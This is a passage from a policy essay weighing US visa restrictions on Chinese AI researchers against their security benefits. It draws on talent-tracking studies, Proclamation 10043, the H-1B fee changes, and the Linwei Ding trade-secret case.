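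Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had never been affiliated with an institution outside China, and 80 had been affiliated with one in the United States. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. They conclude that the United States has a retention problem because it trains researchers who then leave.

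The data can't support that conclusion. Everyone in the sample helped write a DeepSeek paper, so researchers who trained in America and stayed there to work for Google were very unlikely to be included. Sheehan and Zhuang's design suits the question much better because it starts with people in the United States and follows them over time.

Some of the records also look wrong. The 2025 study lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the authors' current employers, which is unlikely for DeepSeek engineers. OpenAlex has probably confused different people who share a name, a common problem with Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. Such errors would exaggerate the staff's American experience, and perhaps their citation counts.

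They would also understate the share of the team who never left China, so the finding that more than half trained and worked only there probably holds. In the existing records, 191 of the 271 researchers have no American affiliation. DeepSeek could have hired most of its researchers even if the United States had kept every Chinese scientist it trained.

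## What visa restrictions are for and what they have done

The main purpose of American restrictions on Chinese researchers is to keep technology from China's military. Studies of science in general suggest that the restrictions, and the political tension around them, have discouraged some Chinese students from coming and led some established scientists to leave. There is much less evidence about AI researchers, and hardly any about how much the restrictions have improved security.

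### The measures

*Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020) barred certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on F and J visas, which are for students and exchange visitors. The ban covers anyone who receives money from, or has ever studied at or worked for, a Chinese organisation that supports "military-civil fusion", which the proclamation defines as China's effort to acquire foreign technology and use it to strengthen its armed forces. It exempts undergraduates, permanent residents, spouses of American citizens, and people in fields that the American government considers of no use to that effort.

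The ban doesn't cover most Chinese students, but it is severe for those it does. A first degree from certain universities is enough to bar a student, whatever they did there. The text doesn't name the universities, and the Secretary of State identifies the people it covers "in his or her sole discretion". The Association of American Universities (AAU) and 40 other associations asked the State Department for a briefing after reports that officials were applying the ban very broadly and delaying students' careers. CSET estimated in 2021 that the ban would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, roughly a fifth of the Chinese students who would otherwise start American graduate programmes in science and technology.

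The proclamation lasts until a president ends it. When Joe Biden took office, a working paper from the Carnegie Endowment called his inauguration an opportunity to re-examine Trump's limits on Chinese scientists, but Biden kept the ban. The University of Massachusetts (2020) was still advising students about it in August 2024, and the ban was still in place in November 2026, when Damien Ma of Carnegie China called for its repeal.

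Neither of the harsher proposals from 2020 took effect. Congress never passed the bill to bar Chinese graduate students from scientific and technical fields, and the administration kept Optional Practical Training, the work permit for new graduates.

The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme of prosecutions, affected many of the same people as visa restrictions. The department started it in 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade-secret theft, and ended it in February 2022 after complaints that investigators were singling out scientists of Chinese descent. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of its best-known cases against researchers collapsed.

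In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with ties to the Communist Party or in critical fields. KrASIA later reported that the revocations had begun. But in August Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, so it's difficult to tell how far the administration meant to go.

The other big change was to the H-1B, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. In September 2025 Trump raised the fee for a new H-1B to $100,000, from between $2,000 and $5,000. According to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026), a federal judge ruled the increase illegal in June 2026 and blocked the government from collecting it. Trump extended the order that September, while an appeals court reviewed the ruling. The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee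 amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) reports that the order now runs until 21 September 2027, but the government can't collect the increase unless the ruling is overturned or suspended.

Even if the government wins, the fee wouldn't apply to most of the people in the 2020 article. Foreigners already in the United States on student visas are exempt, so Google could hire a Chinese doctoral student from Stanford without paying it. It would apply to someone hired directly from Beijing or Zurich. The $100,000 would matter little to Meta but would be a significant expense for a university recruiting a junior researcher. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*, the original order also allowed exemptions for individuals, companies or whole industries, so the government could exempt AI researchers.

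### The case for restriction

Supporters of visa restrictions worry about theft, Beijing's hold over its citizens abroad, and American universities training people who go on to build China's AI. A policy that helps with one of these worries may do little for the others.

On theft, Trump wrote that the Chinese authorities use some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". The claim is about a minority, but an ordinary doctoral student can read unpublished results and copy code without breaking into anything. A university that finds out afterwards can't get the knowledge back.

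The proclamation also describes researchers with past links to the Chinese military as "at high risk of being exploited or co-opted". Researchers can face that risk without being disloyal or dishonest. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support intelligence work, and a researcher in California with parents in Wuhan may find a request hard to refuse. Beijing regards AI researchers as a strategic asset. *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself* (Park, 2026) reported that some prominent researchers and founders at private firms now need government approval to travel abroad. Those controls apply to people living in China, so they don't show that Beijing directs anyone in the United States, but they make the worry about coercion more credible.

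Senator Tom Cotton, a sponsor of the 2020 bill, made the argument about training. He told Fox News that April that Chinese students were welcome to come and study Shakespeare, but "they don't need to learn quantum computing and artificial intelligence from America." This argument applies even when nobody steals anything. Yang Zhilin, for example, broke no law by learning to build language models in Pittsburgh and then founding Moonshot in Beijing.

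I think this third argument has aged worst. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports the Hoover Institution's view that visa curbs alone can no longer close the talent gap, because China now produces leading researchers who never trained abroad. Withholding an American education harms China less than it did in 2020, and the United States loses the students who would have stayed. In MacroPolo's 2019 sample, 88% of Chinese-origin researchers with American graduate training had stayed to work and 10% had gone back, so a ban on similar students would have turned away about nine who would have stayed for each one who would have returned. The ratio could be quite different for graduates of universities with military ties, the people the proclamation covers. A single returnee like Yang might also matter more than nine typical researchers.

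### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to trial evidence described in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models.

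While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

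A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Economic espionage is the more serious charge, because prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Roman Rozhavsky, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

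The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft convictions stood. Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

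The Ding case is good evidence that an insider can steal valuable AI secrets. It is weaker evidence that Beijing sends such people, and it is a weak argument for Proclamation 10043, which covers students and visiting researchers. Ding stole the files as an employee, three years after Google hired him. Better controls at Google would have been a more direct remedy.

Other convictions have the same limitation. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, took more than 3,600 files on technology including sensors that detect missile launches, and received 46 months in prison. The Justice Department identifies him as a dual citizen of the United States and China, so no visa rule would have applied to him.

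We can't tell from any of this how common theft is. Convictions undercount it, because prosecutors see only the thefts that somebody detects, but charges can overcount it. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 China Initiative cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both espionage and trade-secret theft. Many of the others concerned matters such as undisclosed Chinese funding. Chinese enrolment at American colleges and universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to the Quincy Institute, and the known cases are a tiny fraction of that. But a low rate of theft wouldn't settle whether to restrict visas, because one theft of the right files could do more damage than a thousand honest students could make up for.

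### The case for openness

Opponents of broad restrictions rarely deny that theft happens, but they argue that the United States gains more from Chinese researchers than it loses. The Quincy Institute made this case in March 2026, warning that limiting access may weaken China but risks weakening American science more. Sheehan and Zhuang want the government to give the best foreign students research grants and more certainty about their visas, and to invest more in American high schools.

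Some make the same case on competitive grounds. In October 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, warned three cabinet secretaries that a new Chinese visa could lure away technology workers just as Trump was raising barriers to them. Bloomberg Government's *New Chinese Visas to Poach US Tech Talent, House Democrat Warns* (2025) reported that he singled out the H-1B fee and a proposal to limit how long foreign students could stay. China has so far had little success recruiting foreigners, and the more realistic danger is that Chinese graduates will stay in China or return there.

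Kraus (2025), in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, thinks the administration has not made AI talent a priority. When asked about the administration's philosophy on recruiting the world's best AI researchers, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios largely sidestepped the question.

Ma's call to rescind Proclamation 10043 is more specific than most of these proposals. Repeal would readmit the students at the center of the security argument, so it is harder to defend than opposition to a general ban. A president who wanted a compromise could publish the list of universities or make more use of the existing exemption for harmless fields. Using the exemption more would probably achieve little for AI, since hardly anyone in Washington considers it harmless.

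### MacroPolo's calculation

In 2020, MacroPolo estimated how much talent the United States could lose through restrictions. It started from the shares in its first tracker, when the United States had 59% of top-tier researchers and China had 11%. In the most drastic scenario, every Chinese-origin researcher in the United States goes back to China. The United States would then lose 29% of its researchers, which is 17% of the world total (59 × 0.29). Moving those 17 points from the American share to the Chinese one gives about 42% and 28%. The American lead would fall from 48 points to 14, slightly more than the two-thirds drop that MacroPolo reported.

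The bill in Congress would have come closer to a milder scenario, in which only Chinese students lost their visas. MacroPolo calculated that the United States would then lose 32% of its top-tier AI students. The study's other figures imply that students were just under a third of all top-tier researchers in the country, so the immediate loss would be about 10% of the total. That would leave shares of roughly 53% and 17%. The damage would grow each year, because the missing students would have become professors and engineers.

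The proclamation's effect is smaller still. If it keeps out a fifth of Chinese graduate students, and AI students are no more likely than others to come from the listed universities, the direct loss is about 2% of American top-tier researchers at first. This estimate is very rough and leaves out students who don't apply because they expect trouble, but it suggests caution in using the 29% figure to argue against the proclamation.

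Some assumptions behind the drastic scenario overstate the damage to the American lead, and others understate it. If half of those expelled went to Canada, Britain or elsewhere, the American share would still be 42% but China's would be about 19%, and the lead would shrink by about half. American universities would also fill many of the vacant places. But the calculation treats researchers as interchangeable and ignores what their colleagues would lose when a research group broke up.

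Sheehan and Zhuang put the actual shares for 2022 at 42% and 28%, the same as in the scenario. (Carnegie China's later edition puts them at 46% and 27%.) No one had been expelled, but three years of ordinary growth in Chinese research, with more graduates staying in China, had shifted the balance as far as MacroPolo's most extreme policy would have.

An expulsion could still have done harm, and visa policy may not have caused the change. In the scenario, the United States loses more than a quarter of its researchers. In reality its number grew, and China's grew much faster. An expulsion would have come on top of that growth. With the 2025 figures, the United States would lose 36% of its top-tier researchers. Its share would fall from 34% to about 22%, and China's would rise from 41% to about 53%. America depends more on these researchers than it did in 2020, and it no longer has a lead to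 absorb the loss.

### Measured effects

The best evidence on new students comes from *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), which uses career histories and publications to compare ethnically Chinese scientists with others before and after US-China relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. In both cases they became more likely to go to another English-speaking country, which is direct evidence against MacroPolo's assumption that everyone would return to China. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States also fell by 2% to 6%.

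The study covers science and technology in general, and its period ends before Proclamation 10043 took effect. It measures the effect of tension, such as hostile rhetoric, visa delays and investigations. The effect of the ban itself could be larger or smaller.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 established scientists of Chinese origin on the faculties of American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, about 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not leave. Xie and colleagues also showed, from affiliations on published papers, that moves from the United States to China had risen steadily, but the rise began well before the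 China Initiative.

Newer counts have the same timing problem. Sing Tao Daily's *頂尖華人科學家正在加速離開美國* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, cites a preliminary count by researchers at Princeton and Harvard, who found that 668 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts left American institutions for other countries between 2022 and 2026. The China Initiative ended at the start of that period, and cuts to federal research funding near the end of it may explain some of the departures. In a separate Stanford count, the number of scientists returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and much of that growth must reflect what China could offer them.

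AI researchers seem to have been harder to drive out, since 87 of the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed were still at American institutions after six years. One plausible reason is that nearly half of the 87 work for companies, so they don't need federal grants and have less to fear from grant investigators. But the study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have stayed under friendlier policies.

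The relevant evidence on AI students who never came is the rise in China's retention rate, but the tracker can't separate the effect of visa rules from the effects of the pandemic and better jobs in China. The disruption to travel has also outlasted the border closures. Sheehan and Zhuang noted that in late 2025, daily flights between the two countries were below 30% of their pre-pandemic number. A convincing study would compare AI applicants from universities on the State Department's list with similar applicants from universities that narrowly missed being listed, which is difficult while the list is secret.

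None of these studies measures the security benefit. Measuring it would require estimating how many of the excluded students would have passed on something valuable, and how much China would have gained that it couldn't get from published papers, hacking or its own laboratories. The government may hold classified evidence on this. The public record contains a few serious thefts and a plausible argument about coercion. That is enough to justify careful screening for sensitive work, but I don't think it shows that the benefit of excluding thousands of students a year outweighs the harm.
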